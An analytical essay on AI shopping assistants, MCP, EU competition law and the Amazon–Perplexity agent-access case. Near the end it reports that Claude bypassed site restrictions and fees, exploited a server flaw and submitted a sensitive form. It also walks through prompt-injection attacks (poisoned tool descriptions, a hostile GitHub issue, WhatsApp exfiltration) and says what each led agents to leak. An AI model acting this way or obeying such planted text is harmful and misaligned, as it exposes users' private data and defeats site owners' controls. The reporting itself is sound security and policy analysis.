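People usually connect a service by picking it from the assistant's directory, and directories are selective. Claude's directory has about one server for every 82 listings that AgentMarketIndex counted, though many of those listings are probably abandoned or of no interest to the public. Some hosts also let users add a server by its address, so a server outside the directory isn't necessarily blocked, but few shoppers will look for an address.

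OpenAI lets outside companies into ChatGPT through small apps, so a user can play music on Spotify without leaving the conversation. Google has built its own service, YouTube Music, into Gemini. An assistant company that also sells music or runs a shop has a reason to keep rivals out of its assistant. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that such a company could refuse an app, restrict what it can do, or admit only services that don't compete with its own. The authority thinks clear admission criteria and good technical documentation would make this less likely.

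The assistant's influence also depends on how the customer phrases the request. One respondent told the authority that users had to name an outside app before the assistant would use it, but that the model itself picked the merchant and offer for products. The assistant has nearly all the choice of supplier when a customer says "find me a hotel in Lisbon", but little when the customer says "ask Booking.com for a hotel in Lisbon". MCP has no rule for choosing between two shops whose tools both fit the request.

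The assistant then typically presents a few offers, at least three, in a format set by its maker. Suppose 40 shops sell a suitable hose. If the assistant showed three of them at random, each shop would have a 7.5% chance of appearing. A search page showing ten at random would give each shop a 25% chance. Real rankings aren't random, so some shops may never appear. The customer can ask for more offers, but has to think of doing so.

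Several retailers told the Autorité de la concurrence that they don't understand what gets a site into an assistant's answer. Many now rewrite their product pages to make them easier for models to read, a practice called generative engine optimisation. One retailer wanted assistant companies to explain their rankings and perhaps let sellers challenge those rankings.

The shop also learns less about its customers, because the conversation stays with the host. Retailers said losing this information would make it harder to recommend products and adjust their range.

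Payment could also affect the choice. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. It charged $60 per thousand views at first and $25 by April. OpenAI says that a separate system places the ads and that they don't influence the answers, and another assistant company told the Autorité de la concurrence much the same. The authority found no comparable separation for other commercial partnerships. These partnerships may deserve more attention than the ads, because EU law requires online platforms to label advertising, while an assistant could present a partner's product as ordinary advice.

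Labeling ads may not be enough either. In one format being tested, clicking an ad opens a chat with the advertiser, which a user could mistake for more advice from the assistant. Perplexity dropped its ad tests early in 2026 because it feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic said in February that it wanted to keep Claude free of ads.

### What the 84% measures

According to the opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026, a figure from the market research company Sensor Tower. eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* gives the breakdown as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

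These are shares of unique users across mobile apps and the web, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude presumably counts towards each. The shares don't measure revenue, purchases or tool calls.

Different companies lead on other measures. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini were the top three by time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, with nearly 90% of the total. Anthropic's models came first in PostHog's week of MCP traffic. All three measures show a concentrated market, but a shop that sells to the public probably depends most on OpenAI and Google, while a company that sells to programmers may depend more on Anthropic.

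The positions also move. ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March 2026, as Gemini and Claude gained.

### The test with 550 shopping questions

To see where assistants get their product advice, the Autorité de la concurrence asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions that signalled an intention to buy. Of these, 200 were about electronics and household appliances, 100 about transport, and 50 about hotels and other accommodation. It then asked 200 follow-up questions, only about electronics and household appliances, requesting specific offers with prices.

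A program prepared the questions, sent them through the companies' APIs and collected the answers and their sources. The authority adapted the method from a study by PEReN, a French government unit that analyses digital platforms, and published its code and data.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Different websites cited for 100 transport questions | 42 | 112 |
| Different websites cited for 50 accommodation questions | 152 | 276 |
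| Most notable sources | Reddit, for 87% of the opening questions and 49% of the follow-ups | Idealo, in 87% of answers to follow-ups; 123comparer.com and Le Dénicheur, in 44% each |

Gemini drew on more websites in both categories. The low numbers for transport may reflect how few companies run trains and planes. The last row is more useful to a shop. Idealo, 123comparer.com and Le Dénicheur are price comparison sites, so Gemini often relied on businesses that had already sorted the offers. The garden shop might have to be listed on Idealo for Gemini to find it. With ChatGPT, Reddit posts about the shop could matter as much as its own product page.

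The authority describes the results as illustrative and not statistically significant. The test used the APIs, so the answers may differ from those a customer with months of saved conversations would get in the app. It covered advice based on web searches, so it can't show how an assistant chooses among connected MCP servers. It recorded which sources the assistants used, not whether they recommended the best product or favoured a partner.

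### Traffic now and in 2030

French shopping sites get less than 5% of their traffic from assistants. Some respondents to the consultation thought this share could approach 25% by 2030, and *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's English summary of its opinion, gives a range of 20% to 25%. These estimates come from companies in the sector, so they are weaker evidence than the authority's own forecast would be.

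Even 25% would be less than search engines provide. In the first half of 2024, shopping sites got about 39% of their traffic from unpaid search results and a little over 48% from people who came directly. If assistants did reach 25%, and their traffic split the way their users did in May 2026, when ChatGPT had 46.4% of them, ChatGPT would supply about 12% of a shop's visits. Losing those visits would hurt a shop but probably wouldn't put it out of business.

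The share of orders that arrive through each assistant would be a better measure of a shop's dependence than visits, however, because a customer who buys the hose inside the assistant places an order without visiting the shop's site. Visits can also understate how much people use assistants for news. News sites get less than 1% of their traffic from assistants, compared with about 20% from Google's search and news services, partly because a reader who has the answer doesn't need to open the article. A low share of visits can therefore mean that few people use assistants for a purpose, or that many do but don't click through.

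### The other risks and the six recommendations

The Autorité de la concurrence is also concerned about companies that own an operating system, an office suite or a messaging service. They could favour their own assistants, bundle them with products people already need, or give outside assistants worse access to data. Some respondents expect companies to include assistants in their products at a low price until rivals give up, and then raise the price. Others fear that a dominant company could take control of a technical standard and set the terms for everyone who uses it. If agents start to negotiate prices with each other, they might learn to keep prices high without any people agreeing to do so.

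The authority made six recommendations:

1. Public authorities should enforce existing law fully. For new problems, they should try guidelines and consultation first, and any new legislation should be at EU level.
2. Competition authorities should watch investments and partnerships between large digital companies and rival agent developers. They should also check whether users can really choose an alternative to a built-in assistant, and how agents select, rank and recommend services.
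3. Agent developers should have fair access to distribution channels, especially the cloud marketplaces that offer AI models. The European Commission should consider regulating those marketplaces under the Digital Markets Act.
4. Users should get more help to compare assistants and make informed choices. This includes public education, enforcement of consumer law, technical experiments and better coordination between regulators.
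5. Companies with many connected products should let outside agents work with them, and users should be able to change agents without losing significant information or functions.
6. Developers of standards for agent commerce should work openly and prevent a dominant company from gaining excessive control. The standards should be as open as security and reliability allow.

Of the six recommendations, the second would help the garden shop most because it addresses ranking. But none of them would give the shop a right to appear in an assistant's directory or to challenge its place in an answer. The third recommendation concerns marketplaces that sell access to models, not app directories.

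### How far an open protocol spreads power

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, of the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, make the main argument that open protocols can prevent this kind of concentration in *Protocols and Power* (2025). In their view, AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies compete increasingly on "context", the information about users and their work that makes an assistant helpful. More use produces more context, which improves the assistant and attracts more use. If the context stays with one company, its users become reluctant to leave.

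MCP weakens this effect, because a new assistant can use the same servers as ChatGPT. Moure and colleagues point to Cursor, a code editor, which grew from nothing to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months while competing with companies that had far more user data. Its customers can also switch between models from different developers.

The argument depends on two kinds of companies keeping their interfaces open. Services have to offer useful data and functions, and some have become less willing to. Slack, for example, tightened its API limits. The assistant companies also have to share what they know about their users. When the brief appeared in August 2025, OpenAI did not let outside developers retrieve a person's ChatGPT memories, even with that person's consent.

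Even with an open tool interface, an assistant that already knows a customer has an advantage over a new one. Suppose ChatGPT has helped a customer of the hypothetical airline plan ten trips and knows that six of them were rescheduled. It has good reason to suggest the Flex fare, which allows free changes. If the customer switches to a new assistant, MCP gives it the same flights and prices, but it has to guess how often this person's plans change. The airline might hold some of that history, but only for trips with that airline.

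Users can now transfer some of what one assistant has learned about them to another. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a prompt that people can paste into another assistant to make it write out this information, which they then copy into Claude. Google introduced something similar for Gemini in France that spring. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that these tools suit someone who is switching completely, and don't keep two assistants up to date with each other. The company losing the customer could also instruct its model to refuse the request.

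Many people use several assistants, which limits any one company's hold on them. That could change if people start to reach all their other services through assistants, because splitting their accounts and history between two assistants would then be inconvenient.

Default settings are a separate advantage that MCP doesn't address. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners have. Microsoft puts Copilot in Word and Excel, and Meta AI is available in WhatsApp, which has about three billion users. eMarketer links ChatGPT's falling share to rivals that own such products. Defaults clearly help, but they haven't decided the market so far. Claude has gained users without its own operating system or office suite, and ChatGPT is still well ahead of Gemini.

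Being built into another company's product can also bring an assistant fewer users than expected. In 2024, OpenAI reached a deal to put ChatGPT into Apple's Siri and other products, but Apple still decided how prominent ChatGPT would be. According to press reports cited in the opinion, OpenAI later felt that Apple had given ChatGPT too little exposure to bring in the expected users.

Moure and colleagues accept that an open protocol isn't enough by itself. The web and email both run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate browsers and email. MCP might strengthen the largest assistants by giving them more tools. The brief therefore proposes rules to go with the protocol. Large platforms would have to let authorised applications read a user's data and act for the user. Assistant companies would have to make memory portable, perhaps through a separate MCP server that the user chooses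 and several assistants share.

Banking offers a precedent, since EU law requires banks to give licensed companies free access to core account data and payment functions when the customer agrees. This shows that a legal duty to share data can work, but bank records are much more uniform than memories of conversations. A list of payments means the same thing in any application, whereas a stored memory such as "prefers quiet hotels" might be a poor inference by one model. A memory server would also hold health worries, work plans and private quarrels in one place, so the brief recommends security standards, a right to erase memories, and barriers between intimate conversations and advertising.

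The case for MCP is therefore narrower than the brief's most confident passages suggest. The protocol is valuable because it makes it easier to enter the market and to switch. Whether it spreads power much further depends on whether rules or commercial pressure make assistant companies share what they have learned about their users, and MCP provides neither.

### Whether the Digital Markets Act covers assistants

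The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) already covers large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. It lets the European Commission designate such companies as "gatekeepers" and sets rules for them in advance, so the Commission doesn't have to prove harm in each case. Many of the rules aim to stop gatekeepers from favouring their own products. But a company can become a gatekeeper only through a service in one of the categories the law lists, such as search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. As of July 2026, the Commission had not designated any AI service.

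*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, describes the resulting problem. When an existing gatekeeper such as Google adds AI to a service that the law covers, the rules may apply to that AI. A standalone assistant may fit none of the law's categories, however many people use it. The law could therefore constrain Gemini inside Android but not ChatGPT, although ChatGPT has more users.

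Legal scholars disagree about whether the Commission can solve this by interpreting the existing categories broadly or whether the EU has to amend the law. "Virtual assistant" looks like the most promising category. The DMA defines it as software that processes requests and, based on those requests, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot fits this definition poorly if it only answers questions, but rather well if it calls an airline's booking tool, so the spread of MCP may strengthen the case for including assistants. In April 2026, Commission staff wrote that some DMA obligations already applied to certain AI technologies, and that the Commission would look closely at whether to designate services such as virtual assistants.

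ICLE would prefer the EU to rethink the law's whole design and warns against regulating before the market has settled. It argues that AI models have weaker network effects than social networks do, because people gain little when someone else starts using the same assistant. It also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have grown as they did if the established technology companies could simply transfer their dominance to AI.

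That is good evidence that newcomers can challenge Google and Microsoft, but much weaker evidence about the position of a shop or an airline, since a successful newcomer can become a gatekeeper too. The Autorité de la concurrence also sees few direct network effects but describes indirect ones. More users attract more apps and advertisers, which can make the assistant more useful or cheaper and so bring in more users.

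So far, the DMA has helped rival assistants more than the services they use. The Commission has required Google to give outside AI services access to important Android functions. In April 2026, it also proposed making AI chatbots eligible for the search data that Google must share with competitors. Such measures could help the garden shop indirectly by giving customers more assistants to choose from, but they give the shop no claim against a company whose assistant leaves it out.

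Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, might require more openness sooner. The Commission has been considering whether ChatGPT is large enough in the EU to count as a very large platform or search engine. If the Commission decides that it is, OpenAI would have to analyse the risks of the service every year and give authorities access to its algorithms.

### The WhatsApp measures

Competition authorities can also use ordinary antitrust law, as they have done with WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced new terms for businesses that use WhatsApp to reach their customers. The terms, due to take full effect on 15 January 2026, excluded AI assistants that compete with Meta AI. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, and the European Commission opened its own case.

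On 9 June 2026, the Commission imposed interim measures requiring Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing assistants, at least until the Commission finishes the case. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the Commission called WhatsApp an essential way for assistants to reach consumers in Europe. The measures don't establish that Meta broke the law.

The case supports ICLE's view that antitrust law can adapt to AI without a new legal category. But the EU-wide order came nearly eight months after Meta introduced the terms, and in that time a young assistant company could lose a lot of users or run out of money.

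A shop would find it harder to use the same law against an assistant company. It would first have to show that the company was dominant in a defined market, which is difficult while market shares are shifting and many customers use several assistants. It might also struggle to prove that the company had excluded it, because an assistant can repeatedly leave a shop out of its answers without a written rule like the exclusion in Meta's terms.

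## Agents that use a site without its permission

Some large retailers have a problem with agents shopping on their sites without permission, whereas small shops mainly worry that assistants will leave them out. Publishing tools gives a service control only when agents use those tools, and a browser agent can often use the ordinary web page instead.

### The argument that agents can open closed platforms

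Marro and Torr, of the University of Oxford, welcome this in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025). A walled garden is a platform that makes it hard for people to take their data or contacts elsewhere. They say so many platforms are like this because connecting two services takes expensive engineering, and because a platform with many users has little reason to pay for a connection that would help them leave.

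Agents make it easier to connect services in two ways. First, a language model can translate between data formats. For example, it can work out that "surname" in one service means "family name" in another, then write code for the conversion, which other software can reuse without running the model again. Second, an agent can operate pages made for people, so it doesn't need an API. Older automation scripts tended to break when a site moved a button, but an agent can look for the button elsewhere on the page.

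Suppose an airline customer wants to move a record of 120 past trips to a travel-planning service, but the airline offers no way to export it. At two minutes a trip, copying them by hand would take four hours, and most people wouldn't bother. An agent could do it while the customer does something else. Marro and Torr expect time savings like this to lead to "universal interoperability", in which any two digital services can exchange data whether or not their owners planned for it. People could then change services more easily or use several at once. Small organisations such as charities and local councils could connect old systems that they can't afford to replace.

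They also admit serious risks. A malicious page can trick an agent into revealing passwords. An agent may drop a field or invent a match between two formats, so a few of the 120 trips could end up with the wrong dates without anyone noticing. People who only supervise a system are less able to step in when it fails. An agent company with enough users could bargain with services and favour its commercial partners, which would leave users locked in to the assistant instead of the platform.

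The claim that agents make connections cheap is better supported than the claim that platforms can't prevent those connections. For the second claim, Marro and Torr rely largely on agents' improving results with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from software, and on benchmarks such as WebArena, which use practice websites that don't try to keep agents out. A real site can block the agents it detects, insist that they identify themselves, charge them, or sue the company behind them.

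Marro and Torr note that Cloudflare leads suspected AI crawlers through a maze of decoy pages, and they expect harsher measures, including CAPTCHAs that are harder for people too. Some critics would prefer laws that require open APIs, but Marro and Torr reply that agents can help users in the meantime. They accept that unlimited agent traffic could overload platforms and reduce their advertising income, so they think agents should respect the same fees, rate limits and contracts as human developers.

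This concession weakens much of the argument. If agents have to respect contracts, a platform that wants to stay closed can forbid agents in its terms of use. If they don't, the platform has to rely on technical barriers and the courts. Amazon has tried both against Perplexity, an AI start-up.

### How Perplexity's agent shops on Amazon

Amazon first complained to Perplexity in November 2024 about "Buy with Pro", a feature that let paying subscribers buy from Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. According to Amazon's legal complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity promised to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms, and then broke that promise.

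In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer much like Google Chrome. It includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes how the Assistant works on Amazon's site:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
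3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
5. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers direct the shopping without contacting Amazon themselves. The court took its clearest description of this arrangement from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity. Mozilla and three other organisations joined the brief.

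Every browser sends websites a text called a user-agent string, which identifies the software making the request. Comet's string didn't show when a user had switched on the Assistant. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant and still let people use Comet to shop for themselves. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome, to identify its agents and to respect Amazon's decisions about them. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

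Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying", while Amazon argued that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick (Insurance Journal (2025)).

### The injunction that never took effect

To win under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close.

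Her main reason was that permission from an Amazon customer isn't permission from Amazon. She also accepted that Amazon had lost more than $5,000, partly in employee time spent building tools to detect and block Comet. She gave Perplexity a week to ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to intervene. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

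On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Perplexity argued that nobody would say Apple had accessed Amazon's computers in that case. It also accused Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and its ability to "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, while the Assistant decides what to do on them. Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct those decisions. Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs.

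On 4 August, three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which Smith read as a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't break the law itself. The court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't used it to enter Amazon's computers either, because receiving screenshots from a user's computer and sending instructions back doesn't amount to entering Amazon's. The user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The California law defines access more broadly but also applies to the person responsible for it, so that claim was likely to fail too.

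Two further considerations weighed against Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the defendant. Amazon's interpretation might also have made its own customers criminals for helping Perplexity access the site.

Because the court found no access by Perplexity, it didn't decide whether a customer can authorise an agent to use an account after the website's owner has refused permission. Chesney had based her order on that question.

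### The earlier case that Amazon relied on

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it caused messages to go to its users' friends on Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power Ventures liable even though its users had agreed to share the promotion.

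Smith writes that the new case differs "in several respects" but explains only one clearly. In 2016 the court assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers and spent nearly all its analysis on authorisation. That is a legitimate reason not to treat the earlier ruling as settling what "access" means, but it doesn't explain very well why Power Ventures had accessed Facebook and Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon.

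*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, draws a more practical distinction. It says Power Ventures' own systems sent messages directly on Facebook's platform, whereas everything that reaches Amazon from Comet passes through the user's computer. This fits the facts, but it makes an assistant company's liability depend on where its software runs. The company could face more legal risk if it ran the browser on its own servers, even if the customer asked for the same thing and Amazon received much the same requests. Cooley therefore warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't go through the user's computer.

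Perplexity's preferred precedent didn't fit perfectly either. In that case, a lower court found no unlawful access when a browser extension from the company BrandTotal recorded what Facebook sent to users as they browsed normally. The Ninth Circuit noted that the Assistant seems to do more than collect data passively.

The court also considered whether Amazon needed protection before a trial. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which would give customers a worse experience. The court found this harm too abstract. It also thought the evidence of security risks was weak, because only one of the Amazon expert's examples involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. The court thought an injunction would have limited customers' choices and held back a new technology for no good reason.

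### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit predicted who is likely to win on the evidence so far, and the case has gone back to the lower court. The ruling covers only the two computer access laws. The court said it wasn't creating a legal regime for agents, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds or on different facts, for example if the company exercised more control over the Assistant. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

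McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, considers the decision a clear improvement on Chesney's but warns that Perplexity may not be safe yet. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, points to Ticketmaster's 2007 win over RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As Goldman understands the case, Ticketmaster won on several grounds even though the brokers operated the software themselves. Amazon might likewise succeed with a different claim.

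Amazon could instead rely on contract law, but its simplest claim would be against its own customers, who have accepted its terms and whom it wants to keep. To hold Perplexity responsible, Amazon would have to show that the company had also accepted the terms or had wrongly led customers to break them.

Goldman also worries that if every website could create legal barriers through its terms, customers would have to check each site's rules before sending an agent there, and could be liable for an ordinary errand. On the other hand, Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and website operators do need legal power to stop hostile traffic, though he expects them to claim more than they need.

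In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings and followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. It also argued that site owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended actions, as MLex (2026) reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

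Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that server evidence contradicts (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling depends heavily on how Comet communicates, so new evidence on that point could change the outcome.

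### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

On the evening of 20 September, Amazon also began blocking Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use that customers have agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had refused.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. It also says agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without taking their shopping history into account. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

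The complaint about identification is the strongest of these. A shop can hardly investigate a wrong order or a suspicious login if it doesn't know that an agent was involved. The complaint about personalisation is weaker, because some customers may use an agent to avoid Amazon's recommendations. Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools, which gives it a commercial reason to exclude others. Whether that matters legally is a question for competition law.

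The blocking also shows that platforms are less helpless than the "antidote" argument implies. Amazon recognised at least some of Muse's visits, even though it says the agent didn't identify itself. Amazon may not catch every visit, but an agent that often gets a warning page isn't much use for shopping. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

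### How sites recognise and admit automated visitors

The oldest method is robots.txt. The hypothetical airline could use it to ask one crawler, a program that collects pages for search engines or other uses, to stay out of its booking pages:

```text
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /bookings/
```

Under the formal standard for robots.txt, its rules are not a form of access authorisation. The file also works only for software whose name the site knows. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Muse gave Amazon no such name to put in the file, and that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because the CFAA was no longer an option. Even when the site knows an agent's name, it is debatable whether rules for crawlers should apply to an agent that opens one page at a customer's request.

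A user-agent string doesn't prove much, because software can send any name. Some companies publish the network addresses that their crawlers use, as OpenAI did for its first browser, so that sites can check where a request comes from. This works for software that runs on a company's own servers, but Comet's requests come from customers' homes and offices, so their addresses look like any other shopper's.

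Signed requests give firmer evidence of who operates an agent. With Web Bot Auth, the method that OpenAI wants shops to support for ChatGPT Wallet, an agent's operator keeps a private cryptographic key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the site uses the public key to check the signature. The site can then apply its own rule for that operator. The airline could let a known assistant search for flights, limit its searches per hour and keep it away from bookings.

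The signature proves which operator's key signed the request, but not that a customer approved the action or that the agent will behave well. An MCP access token can supply some of that information, but agents using ordinary pages or WebMCP tools don't need one.

Signing is also harder for a browser on the user's computer. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of Comet, someone could extract it and pretend to be Comet. So the agents that benefit most clearly from the August ruling are among the hardest to identify reliably.

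A site can charge visitors once it can identify them. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", which lets a site set a price for each request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives a refusal that includes the price. It can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

If a site charged 1p a page, an agent that checked 150 combinations of dates and airports for one customer would owe £1.50, while a company that copied a million pages would owe £10,000. The charge would be small compared with the price of a plane ticket but could discourage wholesale copying. Charging makes most sense for publishers, who lose advertising income when software reads an article in place of a person. A shop has less reason to charge an agent that has come to buy something, and a fee wouldn't give Amazon a say over whether agents may shop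 there at all, which seems to be what it wants most.

Marro and Torr propose a broader compromise. Sites would publish permission documents that state what agents may do, how often and at what price, and agents would carry proof of who sent them. Marro and Torr fear that without such a system, sites will ban all agents. But sites can also use this identification to refuse agents. Amazon had already said it would block the Assistant, so Perplexity had little commercial reason to label it. Assistant companies are more likely to identify their agents if identified agents usually get in, perhaps with limits, and hidden ones are usually blocked.

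### What Claude did on real websites

Sites also have to worry about what an agent does after it gets in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
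- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic informed each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

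Anthropic's report is better evidence for the sites' general concern than most of what Amazon gave the Ninth Circuit, because it describes actions on real systems and comes from the company that made the model. It doesn't show that Comet or Muse behaves the same way. The cases came from testing and internal use, so they also can't show how often agents do such things for ordinary customers.

The behaviour involving tokens and fees is the most worrying for the methods described above. A site that asks for payment needs to enforce the demand in its own software, because an agent may try to get around it. In its August ruling, the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's visits to Amazon as the user's own, and the user had asked for them. The court didn't have to consider an agent that bypasses a fee its user was willing to pay, or submits a form the user never wanted. It is much harder to say that the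 user did those things.

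## How tool descriptions and results can mislead an agent

Agents can misbehave on their own, as Claude did at Anthropic, but outsiders can also steer them through prompt injection. Under MCP, the regular channels for planted instructions are the tool descriptions that servers provide and the results that the tools return.

### Why a model can't be sure whose instructions it is reading

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP agents, write the model's input at step *t* as a bundle of four things:

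*c*ₜ = (*h*, *p*, *S*ₜ, *R*≤ₜ)

Here *h* is the host's fixed instructions, *p* is the user's request, *S*ₜ is the set of tool descriptions and schemas, and *R*≤ₜ is every result so far. The model chooses its next action based on all four. When the garden shop's customer asks for a hose, the customer has written only *p*, and the assistant company wrote *h*. *S*ₜ and *R*≤ₜ may come from any server the customer has connected, or from strangers whose text that server passes on.

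Hosts usually label the parts of a model's input, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But this training doesn't work every time, whereas a well-written ordinary program always keeps a product review separate from its own commands. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent can't distinguish its owner's instructions from malicious ones that a tool's maintainer has inserted. The best current models refuse many planted instructions, so the programmer Simon Willison's claim that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens" is too strong for them. But nobody can say in advance which planted instructions they will follow.

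### A poisoned description

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. In this attack, the attacker runs a server and hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads in full and the user often doesn't see.

In the company's demonstration, the tool's description said it added two numbers, but also instructed the agent to collect private files and hand them over. The code editor Cursor complied, sending the test attacker a key for logging in to other computers and a settings file of the kind that often holds passwords for other MCP servers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the files' contents.

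A host can't solve this by telling the model to ignore instructions in descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain instructions too. The hypothetical airline might reasonably tell the agent to call `search_flights` before `book_flight`.

### Hostile text in a result

An attacker can mislead an agent without running a server, by planting instructions in content that a legitimate server returns. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official server. The test user had a public repository, where anyone can report a problem, and several private ones. The researchers planted instructions in a public problem report, and the user asked Claude to look through the open reports. The agent then fetched private information, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, and published it in the public repository.

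Nobody had tampered with GitHub's server or its tools. The agent's permissions covered both kinds of repository, so one hostile report could connect them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the American intelligence agency NSA, rightly criticises those broad permissions. But it blames "malicious or compromised tools" and so misses the most worrying part of the demonstration, that a user who had carefully checked every tool would still have been exposed.

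### One server interfering with another

A malicious server can also change how an agent uses a trusted one. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server that offered a daily fact. The malicious server first showed a harmless tool description, then silently replaced it after the user approved the tool. The new description contained instructions for the agent to handle WhatsApp messages differently. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker with the user's chat history attached.

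The agent never had to call the daily-fact tool, so a record of tool calls would show only calls to the WhatsApp tools. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because it protects messages as they travel between devices, and the agent could already read them.

MCP is designed to keep servers apart, so the garden shop's server shouldn't receive the customer's conversation about a mortgage. But the host gives the same model every server's tool descriptions, so one server's description can affect how the model uses another server's tools. In another Invariant Labs test, a bogus calculator's description led the agent to send all the user's emails to an attacker, even though the user had named a different recipient.

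Two days after publishing the WhatsApp demonstration, the researchers added a version that didn't need a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. Their first attempt failed, and the attack was somewhat harder than one using a tool description. They suggest that models may treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions.

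### Flaws that have nothing to do with persuasion

Some MCP incidents are ordinary software bugs. The attacker sends input that a program fails to check, or calls a function that doesn't require a login. These attacks work whichever model the agent uses.

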